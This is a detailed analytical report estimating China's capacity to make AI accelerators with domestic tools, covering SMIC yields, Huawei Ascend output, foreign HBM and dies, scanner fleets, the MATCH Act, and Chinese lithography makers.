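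Two reports put SMIC's yield on AI chips at about 20%. One concerns Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer that aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, four out of five of its dies miss their targets. Those targets can include frequency and voltage, so Cambricon might be able to sell some of the rejects as lower-grade chips.

The other concerns Huawei's Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* relays the 20% figure but doubts it, on the grounds that the reporter may have misunderstood the source and production at such a yield would make no financial sense. The financial argument is weak, because Huawei cannot legally take its designs to TSMC and has state backing. The figure is also physically plausible. If SMIC's version of the die is about 665 mm², a 20% yield implies 0.24 defects per cm², and a phone die made at that defect density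 would yield 72%, almost the same as Epoch AI's assumption. The match doesn't confirm either number, but the same process can have a very poor yield on a large accelerator and a good one on phone chips.

Before full-scale production began, industry sources expected a yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5 nm-class process, according to a Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki. That figure is hard to use without a die size. A 400 mm² die would yield 3% if the figure referred to a 140 mm² phone chip, or 48% if it referred to a 665 mm² accelerator die.

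Some figures cited as SMIC's yields are assumptions in a forecast. 3DTested relays a SemiAnalysis scenario in which half of SMIC's advanced output goes to Ascend chips and Huawei gets over 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026, "even at a below 50% yield". SemiAnalysis elsewhere conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. Half of that for three months is 90,000 wafers, so each wafer would have to give about 56 good dies. That would take a yield of 69% with 665 mm² dies, or 45% with 456 mm² dies, the size of the main die in the original Ascend 910. The scenario therefore requires either more capacity than the conservative estimate or a smaller die than the one in the 910C.

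Consultant Sam Wang's yield estimates for Huawei chips also come from models. The 910C is little help in estimating SMIC's yields, because TSMC made many of its logic dies.

N+3 probably has a lower yield than N+2. TrendForce described N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because of its very fine wiring. Huawei's Tingbo He, however, said that the yield of the stacked 2026 phone chip is already slightly better than its predecessor's, according to the AI-generated summary published with Caixin's article. Huawei was promoting the chip at the time, though, and the predecessor's yield is not public.

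A reasonable central guess for the yield of a 400 mm² die on N+3 is about 35%, though anything from 15 to 60% is hard to rule out.

### Eight months from wafer to chip

SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Multipatterning accounts for some of the difference because it adds steps, and wafers may also wait a long time for scarce tools.

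A long production cycle reduces a fab's output while production is growing, but not once it runs at a steady rate. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month finishes 10,000 a month (before losses) whether each takes three months or eight, though with the eight-month cycle it has 80,000 unfinished wafers on hand instead of 30,000. If wafer starts double every year, a fab with an eight-month cycle finishes wafers at 63% of the rate it currently starts them, compared with 84% for a three-month cycle.

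A long cycle also slows improvement. Engineers can catch some faults during processing, but they find others only when they test the finished die. A fab that waits for those tests after each process change can complete only one or two rounds a year on an eight-month cycle, compared with four on a three-month cycle.

### The same yields on Chinese tools

Every yield in this section comes from a line that runs largely on foreign tools. No advanced logic line is known to run entirely on Chinese tools, so no one has reported a yield for one. Less precise etchers, dirtier deposition chambers or weaker inspection tools would each raise the defect density, though by an unknown amount.

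If the defect density doubled from 0.26 to 0.52 per cm², the yield of a 400 mm² die would fall from 35% to 12%, and a wafer would give about 18 good dies instead of 50. Huawei could recover much of this loss by shrinking the dies again. At 200 mm², the yield would return to 35% and a wafer would give about 108 good dies, which together contain slightly more working silicon than the original 50 larger dies. But each accelerator would then need four logic dies instead of two, with more links between them and more chances for an assembly fault to waste the whole package.

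Smaller dies help less against overlay errors, which would be more common with a less accurate scanner. A badly aligned exposure can spoil every die it covers, whatever their size. N+2 chips have been on sale since 2023, so SMIC has had years to raise its yields on imported machines. Some of what it learned would carry over to Chinese tools, but the settings for each machine would not. Engineers would have to work them out again on a process that takes months to show results.

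## Counts of current output, less foreign dies, memory and tools

Estimates of how many AI accelerators Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. A US official put the number at 200,000 at most, while SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 and Epoch AI 800,000. The two higher figures include chips with logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and SMIC used many imported tools to make its dies. Subtracting the foreign dies, then the memory and then the tools shows how much China could have made alone.

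### Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026

SemiAnalysis could not count the chips directly, so it compared the supply of logic dies with that of memory and concluded that memory limited production. It estimates 805,000 chips for 2025, of which 653,000 are Ascend 910Cs and most of the rest are presumably older 910Bs. Its estimate for 2024 is 507,000 chips, mostly 910Bs.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, the sum of what each of Huawei's memory sources could support. Half of these are Ascend 950PRs, and that figure of 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, which could slip. If a wafer takes eight months to become a packaged Ascend, as JP Morgan estimated, any chip that ships by the end of 2026 had to be started by the end of April. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report, but that report also described what Huawei expected to ship.

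Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree on 2025, but their estimates are probably not independent, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Epoch AI takes its figures for Chinese memory wafers from SemiAnalysis, and both assume the same stockpile of 13 million foreign memory stacks.

Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million Huawei chips into 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. At the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches 6% of Nvidia's, or about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production, which implies another 220,000 H100e from Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and others. Huawei's share would be lower than 80% if Cambricon got near its target of 500,000 chips and they were about as fast as Huawei's.

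### Logic dies from TSMC

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought the wafers through another company, Sophgo, for roughly $500 million. The two figures are consistent, assuming a price of $10,000 per wafer. At that price, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, and 2.9 million dies would be 58 from each. About 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so the implied yield is a little over 70%, which is plausible for TSMC.

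SemiAnalysis had earlier thought these dies mattered much less. In October 2024, its report *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described the TSMC supply as thousands of wafers, a low volume compared with what SMIC was making for the 910B. Eleven months later, SemiAnalysis credited the TSMC dies with carrying Huawei through 2024 and 2025.

The stockpile was large enough to cover both years without SMIC. The 2025 chips needed about 1.46 million dies (two for each 910C and one for each of the others), and the 2024 chips needed about 0.5 million if all were 910Bs. Packaging losses of 20%, the rate Epoch AI assumes, raise the total to about 2.5 million. SMIC made some of these dies, but Huawei's shipments don't show that it made many. The American Enterprise Institute says that most of the 2025 chips used TSMC dies.

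This might explain the official US figure. If about three-quarters of the 2025 chips had TSMC dies, only about 200,000 had Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis rejects that figure and expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But it also expected many of those dies to go unused for lack of memory, and unused dies count towards SMIC's output but not Huawei's shipments. The official figure could therefore be roughly right for finished chips with Chinese dies but far too low for SMIC's capacity.

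In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, so some of the 910Cs that Huawei assembled in 2026 probably still contained them. Subtracting foreign dies from the 2026 total therefore removes an unknown share of the 910Cs and none of the 950s, whose dies SMIC makes.

### Memory from Samsung

China acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls ended the trade, and SemiAnalysis attributes 11.4 million of them to direct sales by Samsung. The United States announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates.

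A 910C takes eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million chips if Huawei got all of them and wasted none. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80%, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025:

(300,000 910Bs × 4 stacks + 610,000 910Cs × 8 stacks) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

where 0.8 is the share of packages that survive assembly. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would support 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then adds 150,000, on the assumption that memory smuggled in 2025 had saved that many chips' worth of the stockpile, and arrives at 430,000 910Cs for 2026.

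The size of the leftover stockpile depends heavily on how many of the 2024 chips drew on it. With SemiAnalysis's shipment figures for all of 2024 and 2025, the same calculation gives about 9.8 million stacks used, leaving enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis also expected China to run out of foreign HBM around the end of 2025. The size of the stockpile affects the total for 2026 but not the Chinese remainder, which excludes all chips made with foreign HBM.

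The smuggling estimate is the weakest number in the model, and Epoch AI calls it speculative. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggled HBM into China, treated all revenue above their normal level as smuggling, and divided that excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. SemiAnalysis thinks this route closed in 2025 after it exposed the scheme, though it doesn't rule out others. For 2026, the estimate amounts to only 80,000 chips.

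Excluding chips with foreign memory as well leaves almost none of the 2025 output. CXMT had not yet shipped much HBM, so nearly every Ascend chip made that year, including those with SMIC dies, must have used foreign HBM.

### What remains of the 2026 total

Epoch AI's mix for 2026 is 750,000 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. The 1.07 million 950s, at 0.505 H100e each, come to 541,000 H100e, so the 910Cs must account for the other 339,000, or about 0.79 each. Removing the 910Cs and the 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM leaves 990,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100e.

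| Huawei's output in 2026 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |
| Without the 910Cs | 1,070,000 | 541,000 |
| Also without the 950DTs on smuggled HBM | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Also without the 950PRs, if their memory is foreign | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Also without chips from imported scanners | about 0 | about 0 |

Three-quarters of the 500,000 H100e counts only if the 950PR's memory is Chinese, and no teardown has shown who makes it. Epoch AI infers that the memory resembles LPDDR, the cheaper and slower kind common in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT made enough LPDDR by early 2026 to supply the chip, so a Chinese source is likely but unproven. If the memory came from abroad, the count would fall to the 121,000 H100e from 950DTs.

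The 950PRs provide 76% of the arithmetic in the 990,000 chips but only 56% of the memory bandwidth.

SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It expected CXMT's HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 950DTs. It also considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei still used slower memory in a chip for the part of the work it affects least, which is why Epoch AI's total is much higher than Chinese HBM alone would allow.

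Other Chinese designers would add little to the remainder. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, plus all the output of XMC, which produces a tenth as much as CXMT. If the other designers got as much compute from each stack as Huawei does, their quarter of CXMT's supply would support roughly 36,000 H100e.

### Wafer capacity at SMIC and Huawei

SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC also has to use this capacity to make phone processors and to supply other customers such as Cambricon.

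Huawei's Chinese-memory chips need only a small part of SMIC's 2026 capacity. The 990,000 950s contain 1.98 million logic dies, and SMIC would need to make about 2.5 million to allow for packaging losses. That takes 4,100 wafers a month, or 7% of capacity, at 50 good dies per wafer, the central estimate from the teardown evidence. At the pessimistic 19 good dies, it takes 10,900 wafers a month, or 18%. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made on older scanners at about 40%, half the usual rate. They don't give a die size, but their figure is close to the 35% yield behind the central estimate.

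China's requests in trade talks also suggest that logic wafers are not the main constraint. According to SemiAnalysis, in 2025 it asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

SemiAnalysis overstates output when it claims that at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". Each wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would yield 1.6 million dies a month if every die worked. At the estimated 14 good dies per wafer, they yield 280,000 a month, or 3.4 million a year. The 950's dies are smaller, so the same wafers would yield 2.9 million a month if every die worked, and about 1 million at a 35% yield. SemiAnalysis's own ceiling for 2026, assuming unlimited memory, is just over 5 million 910Cs, which would need about 10 million dies, or fewer than a million a month.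 SemiAnalysis probably meant "per year".

Huawei is also building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that these fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, up from almost nothing in 2022 and enough to make them the world's fourth-largest buyer. SemiAnalysis later cited reports that the fabs together could out-produce SMIC in 2026, but it gave no wafer count. In September 2025, SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips. Even if the new fabs matched SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month, Huawei would lack the memory to turn the extra dies into accelerators.

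A chip from Huawei's own fab would not count as all-domestic either. According to Patel and colleagues, more than half of the equipment for the network came from American companies.

### The imported scanners

The lowest estimate of China's fleet, from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), is more than 300 DUV machines. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Both figures probably cover only immersion scanners, because ASML shipped 374 DUV machines of all types worldwide in 2024 alone.

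Spending figures support a fleet of about this size. IO+ reports that Chinese firms spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. The American Enterprise Institute valued the roughly 90 immersion scanners that China bought in 2024 at $5–7 billion, or $56–78 million each. At those prices, $13 billion would buy about 170 to 230 machines, enough to double a fleet of 170.

SMIC's advanced lines need only a fraction of these scanners. The earlier estimate was that a modern ASML scanner can process 28,900 wafers a year on a 7 nm-class process. At that rate, making 60,000 wafers a month takes 25 scanners, and making 80,000 takes 33. If SMIC's newest process needs as many exposures as a true 5 nm-class one, it would take 42 and 56 scanners. The rest make memory and older kinds of logic chips.

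Export rules have done little to separate the machines used for advanced chips from those used for older ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that Chinese firms were buying advanced DUV machines that the rules deny only to particular companies. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One makes advanced chips and is on the US blacklist, while the other officially runs only older processes and could import tools freely. An import record for the second building is therefore weak evidence of which chips its scanners print.

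Chinese chipmakers depend on foreign tools for much more than lithography. TrendForce reports that SMIC and other Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment in one year from the five leading toolmakers in the United States and allied countries, 66% more than in 2022. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of foreign tools in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, so even the Chinese memory in the 950DT comes from plants that rely on foreign machines.

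Chinese scanners have contributed almost nothing so far. A supply-chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* called local lithography "a blank spot" and said that most production lines still used ASML or Nikon machines. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner codenamed Mount Everest, but Tom's Hardware gives 2027 as the earliest target for using it on a production line. Excluding chips made with imported scanners therefore reduces 2026 output to about zero, apart from any test wafers SMIC has run.

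### How long the imported tools would last without foreign service

If foreign suppliers withdrew, China would still have the machines but would lose the ASML staff who often do the half-yearly maintenance on them. For some years, its output might depend more on keeping the old machines running than on building new ones.

Patel and colleagues made the most drastic forecast. They predicted that a ban on sales and service for every tool with any American content, including etchers and deposition machines from Japan, would leave Chinese fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". For scanners alone, TrendForce relays a report whose sources expected the immersion fleet to degrade sharply within a year without ASML's routine maintenance. Both forecasts come from people arguing for tighter controls, and no Chinese fab has yet gone through a complete cut-off. SMIC has kept expanding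 even though the United States bars its own citizens from servicing restricted equipment in China, but it has still been able to call on Dutch and Japanese engineers.

Other observers expect China to cope better. IO+ cites critics who think Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they have. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, the Chinese scanner maker, which could hire ASML's local staff and extract the machines' data.

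China's large scanner fleet gives it a substantial reserve. If half of the working scanners failed each year without foreign service, even with engineers salvaging parts from broken ones, a fleet of 340 would fall to 170 after one year, 85 after two, about 43 after three and 21 after four. SMIC would have enough scanners for 80,000 advanced wafers a month until the fourth year, provided the state moved machines from other fabs as needed. At the central yield, making the logic dies for Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese memory would take only two scanners.

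This calculation is too optimistic for several reasons. CXMT needs scanners as well, and taking them from factories that make chips for cars and appliances would reduce the supply of those chips. The fleet includes older models with worse overlay. Salvage also fails when the same part wears out in every machine at about the same time, as parts of the laser do. And a fab with working scanners still stops if it cannot maintain its foreign etchers or inspection tools, and the reserve of those may be smaller. Still, China could lose many of its scanners within a year and keep making AI chips for several more years, because AI chips use so little of the fleet.

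### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in both chambers of the US Congress on 2 April 2026, would test these forecasts. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If they refused, the United States would extend its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. ASML's scanners could fall under that rule because their light sources come from Cymer, a company in California.

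The bill covers service as well as sales. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that suppliers would need licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese facilities, and that the US government would generally refuse them. The Senate version allows 150 days for diplomacy, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill by Amuse on X, says the House version allows 240 days and forbids officials from using its waiver to accept weaker allied rules.

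The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Its sponsors wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, and Hindustan Times expected Congress to decide within weeks. The Dutch government was lobbying to stop it, with the European Union's support. Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Rules it issued in April allow it to fine foreign companies for complying with foreign laws it considers improper, so ASML could face penalties whether or not it complied with the act.

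If Congress passed the Senate version at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run out around the end of May 2027, and the extension around the end of August. Chinese fabs would probably spend those months buying spare parts, much as Chinese firms bought 7 million HBM stacks from Samsung in the month before the memory controls took effect.

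## Scanner production, from reports on the makers

All-domestic output depends on scanners that China can build itself. By July 2026, a Chinese company had reportedly begun making a handful of immersion scanners a year. The company has published nothing, and nearly everything known about these machines comes from a few anonymous people.

### The July 2026 report

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* was the first report, on 27 July. It cited two people familiar with the situation and didn't name the manufacturer. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the report, the company aimed to build around five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and the first would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A day later Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one source.

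Most later articles repeat these two. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026), for example, cites Tom's Hardware, which cites The Information. The figures of five and 20 therefore come from two people, who were describing a plan.

ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, compared with five a year for the Chinese effort. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes the Chinese effort as low-volume production, which is more accurate than "mass production". It adds that the three customers will use the first machines for validation on production lines, not to make chips in volume.

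Accounts of deliveries conflict. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) stated that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. Two days earlier, Potkin had described deliveries as expected during the year. Aishengna had fallen behind schedule and is unlikely to have delivered its whole year's output by July, so DIGITIMES may have misread the plan or counted earlier test machines. Yuliangsheng, whose team Aishengna absorbed, had reportedly delivered three test machines by late 2025. All About Industries gives both five and six as the number for 2026. On 5 November, *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, still listed about five deliveries as expected in 2026. Neither Aishengna nor any of its customers appears to have confirmed a delivery.

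### The companies behind the machine

SMEE, founded in 2002, was for two decades China's main hope for a domestic scanner. Yuliangsheng was founded in 2022 and has a registered capital of 1 billion yuan, or about $149 million. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) lists SiCarrier among Yuliangsheng's shareholders. SiCarrier is a Shenzhen toolmaker founded in 2021, which AI Futures Project describes as a spin-out from Huawei. SiCarrier showed around 30 tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, but no scanner.

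Two people told Nikkei that Huawei, SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng were developing an immersion scanner together. Other sources said that SMEE was lending staff and giving technical help to Yuliangsheng, so the two teams had probably worked together before Aishengna took them over.

Aishengna dates from August 2023, has a registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and has no website. Corporate records give some support to the Reuters source's account of Aishengna's origins. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai, and one of Aishengna's two shareholders is Shanghai Electric Holding. SMEE also belongs to the Shanghai Electric group, according to IT之家's *我国前道光刻装备自主化阶段性成果，上海微电子新一代光刻机模型亮相*, an article on a Chinese technology site. These links among the three companies don't show whether Aishengna builds scanners, how many it builds or how well they work.

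### Conflicting claims about SMEE

SMEE's scanners have similar model numbers, and news reports sometimes apply a claim about one model to another. The third letter indicates the light source. "A" stands for argon fluoride (ArF), the laser gas that produces 193 nm light. A scanner can use this light dry or with water under the lens.

| Machine | Light | Claimed status | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
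| SSB800 | i-line, 365 nm | In volume production for chip fabs | Steady sales of SMEE's i-line tools, mostly for packaging |
| SSC800 | KrF, 248 nm | In volume production for chip fabs | One government order in December 2025 |
| SSA600 | Dry ArF, 193 nm | In mass production by May 2025 | A prototype in 2011 and negligible sales since |
| SSA800 | Immersion ArF, 193 nm | Finished, according to a shareholder's post in December 2023, soon deleted | No known sale or use in a fab |

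In December 2025, China's science ministry awarded SMEE about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner, the SSC800/10. TrendForce's *China's SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025) relays checks by Chinese technology sites, which found a KrF machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, although some sources had claimed that it could make 28 nm-class chips. ASML shipped its first KrF scanner in 1991, and its immersion tools have a resolution of 38 nm, nearly three times as fine as the SSC800/10's.

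SMEE made its strongest claims at a Shanghai trade fair in November 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that SMEE said more than 90% of the key components in its front-end scanners are Chinese. *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), from the business newspaper 21st Century Business Herald (21世纪经济报道), names the models on sale as the SSC800 and SSB800. The claims therefore concern KrF and i-line machines, not immersion scanners. SMEE didn't mention its SSA600, which fits AI Futures Project's finding that this model has hardly sold.

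In March 2026, City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) described the technology that SMEE showed at another trade fair as "100 percent in-house". This doesn't contradict the later 90% figure, because a company can design a whole machine in-house and still buy some of its parts abroad. The 90% figure is more credible because it is more specific and less flattering, although SMEE decides which components count as "key".

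SMEE says its machines have supported an output of more than 10 million wafers, which could have come from a small fleet or a large one. A KrF or i-line scanner that exposed 150 wafers an hour and ran for 92% of the year, the operating rate SMEE gives, would make 1.2 million passes a year. If SMEE counts a wafer each time it passes through a scanner, four machines would reach 10 million in about two years. If it counts finished wafers that each went through its scanners 20 times, it would need more than 80 machines to reach 10 million in two years. If SMEE's 92% measures the same thing as ASML's 97% uptime, SMEE's machines lose nearly three times as much time as ASML's.

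The evidence against SMEE is also weak. An anonymous equipment executive told Nikkei about visiting a chipmaker where an SMEE scanner still didn't work properly after a year, but the executive was repeating what a client had said. An anonymous expert quoted in *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider, said that SMEE had been promising a 28 nm-class scanner "in half a year" for about a decade.

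SMEE's KrF and i-line machines are probably running in some Chinese fabs, though how many is unknown. There is no similar evidence that its dry ArF machine is in use. Any progress SMEE made on the SSA800 may have moved to Aishengna with the team.

### The immersion scanner's reported capability

Reports on Aishengna's scanner agree that it prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach the 7 nm class only with multipatterning. A fab can attempt 7 nm-class multipatterning on any immersion scanner, but whether the chips work depends largely on overlay.

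The 28 nm claim doesn't show how good the lens is either, because a lens with an aperture of 1.2 or 1.35 could print the finest wiring in a 28 nm-class chip. That wiring has a pitch of about 90 nm, or lines of 45 nm. For an aperture of 1.35, the maximum for ASML's immersion tools, the resolution formula gives a k1 of 45 × 1.35 / 193, or 0.31. An aperture of 1.2 gives 0.28, which is harder but still above the physical floor of 0.25. The difference would matter more for SMIC's N+3 process, which has some wiring layers at a pitch of 80 nm. A lens with an aperture of 1.35 can just print these in one exposure, at a k1 of 0.28. With an aperture of 1.2, k1 would be slightly below 0.25, so each of these layers would need a second exposure.

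Aishengna has not published the machine's throughput, overlay or uptime. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng prototype to ASML's NXT:1950i, the older scanner on which the "slower tool" in the throughput calculation is based. AI Futures Project rates the 2025 prototype lower, at about ASML's 2007 level, and expects the machine planned for 2027 to resemble the NXT:1950i.

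Even a perfect copy of the NXT:1950i would be poorly suited to making AI chips. According to AI Futures Project, that model could reach the 22 nm class with double patterning, well short of 7 nm. This is partly why the project forecasts that a 7 nm-capable Chinese scanner will be in commercial use in the mid-2030s. SMIC could still use Chinese scanners for the easier immersion layers and keep its Dutch machines for the finest ones. The same Dutch machines could then support more chip production, but the chips would not be made with an all-domestic toolchain.

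JP Morgan analysts, quoted by The Straits Times, argued that building a handful of scanners is very different from building ones that perform reliably over thousands of wafer runs. That performance depends mainly on the projection optics, the wafer stage and the laser. Aishengna has disclosed nothing about these parts, so the best evidence comes from other Chinese products.

### Projection optics

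The projection optics shrink the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. Most glass is opaque at 193 nm, so lens makers use very pure fused silica and some calcium fluoride crystal. Even these absorb a little light and warm up, which shifts the focus. Less pure material absorbs more, so the scanner has to use less light or pause for corrections, and throughput falls.

Polishing is at least as difficult. A perfect lens would bring all parts of the light wave to the image in step. The wavefront error is the typical distance by which they are out of step. If the errors on the lens surfaces are independent, then

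wavefront error ≈ (n − 1) × e × √N

where n is the refractive index of the glass (about 1.56 for silica at this wavelength), e is the typical height error on each surface and N is the number of surfaces. The best immersion lenses have a wavefront error of around 1 nm. To match that with 40 surfaces, the polisher has to keep e below 0.28 nm, roughly the width of an atom, on every one of them.

Wavefront errors blur the image and reduce its contrast. They also affect overlay, because some shift fine and coarse patterns by different distances. Two exposures can then be misaligned even if the stage put the wafer in the right place. This would make Dutch and Chinese scanners even harder to match, because their lenses would have different errors.

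The German firm Zeiss has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes them works exclusively with ASML, so Aishengna cannot order the same lens. AI Futures Project notes that many Chinese component suppliers grew out of state research institutes, such as the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, rather than commercial firms. Huawei has also hired optics specialists for its research institutes in Germany, a source told Nikkei.

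The best-documented Chinese lens is the one in SMEE's KrF machine. SMEE says it is domestic, has a large aperture and matches leading foreign products in image quality. However, the machine's 110 nm resolution is not very demanding, since at a k1 of 0.35 it requires a numerical aperture of only 0.79. Immersion lenses have apertures of up to 1.35, and they must be made more accurately because they work at a shorter wavelength. If Aishengna's scanner prints 28 nm-class features as reported, it has an immersion lens, but nobody has said publicly who made the lens or where the glass comes from.

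### The wafer stage

The stage moves the wafer under the lens while a second stage moves the mask in step with it, four times as fast. At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner has 13 seconds to expose about 100 fields of up to 26 × 33 mm on each wafer, or 0.13 seconds per field. If the exposure takes half of that time, and braking, turning and lining up the next field take the other half, the wafer has to move 33 mm in 0.065 seconds, or 0.5 metres per second.

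At that speed the wafer travels 1 nm in two billionths of a second. If the wafer and the mask fall out of step by more than that, the pattern lands in the wrong place or blurs. A slower stage is easier to control but processes fewer wafers per hour, so a toolmaker with a mediocre stage has to give up some throughput or some overlay accuracy.

Water makes the job harder. If the stage moves too fast, the film of water under the lens can break up and leave droplets or bubbles, which cause defects. Evaporation also cools the wafer. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree Celsius, so a change of a hundredth of a degree moves the edge of a 300 mm wafer by 4 nm relative to its centre. The scanner can correct for an even change in size, but the distortion from uneven cooling is much harder to correct.

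Modern scanners have two wafer stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. IT之家 cites an estimate that this raises output by about 35%. SMEE says it developed the dual stages in its current dry machines itself. Of the main subsystems in Aishengna's scanner, the stages seem the most likely to be Chinese.

The 15 nm overlay error reported for the SSC800 is the only public figure that gives a rough indication of how good SMEE's stages are. It is five times the error of ASML's 2010 immersion tool. The figure may understate what Chinese engineers can do, because overlay also depends on the lens and alignment sensors, and a KrF machine for coarse layers doesn't need the best stage SMEE can build. But even a 5 nm error would be too large for lines 20 nm wide.

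### The excimer laser

The laser has to deliver enough light for the speed of the stage. The relationship is

scan speed = power at the wafer ÷ (dose × width of the field)

At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre and a field width of 2.6 cm, scanning at 50 cm per second requires about 4 watts of light at the wafer. The laser has to be many times more powerful because the optics lose most of its light.

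The light also has to be almost a single colour. Glass bends each wavelength by a slightly different amount, so a mixture of wavelengths blurs the image, and lens makers have too few usable materials to cancel the effect. An argon fluoride laser naturally emits light spread over a few tenths of a nanometre, but an immersion scanner needs a line width of less than a thousandth of a nanometre. Filtering out the rest wastes most of the power. Modern lasers therefore produce a weak, narrow beam in one gas chamber and amplify it in a second, with the two discharges timed to within billionths of a second.

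Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent hold more than 80% of the market for these lasers, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML owns Cymer. Gigaphoton is Japanese, so the laser could well be one of the "critical parts" that Aishengna reportedly imports from Japan, though no source has named those parts.

Beijing RSLaser, the Chinese maker, shipped the country's first high-power excimer laser in 2018. Its prototype argon fluoride laser, intended for 90 nm and 65 nm-class scanners, fires 4,000 pulses a second. Lasers for immersion tools typically fire 6,000, so at the same energy per pulse the prototype would deliver two-thirds of the power. If a scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour spends half its time on exposure, exposure would take 50% longer and throughput would drop to 220, which would be tolerable. Line width and stability are larger doubts. Tom's Hardware gives no figures for either, but describes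 the prototype as generations behind what a 28 nm-class immersion tool requires.

Lasers also wear out. One that fires 6,000 times a second for half the year produces about 95 billion pulses, and at that rate its gas chambers and some of its optics need regular replacement. A scanner with a Japanese laser so needs Japanese spare parts for as long as it runs, whereas a foreign lens might last the life of the machine.

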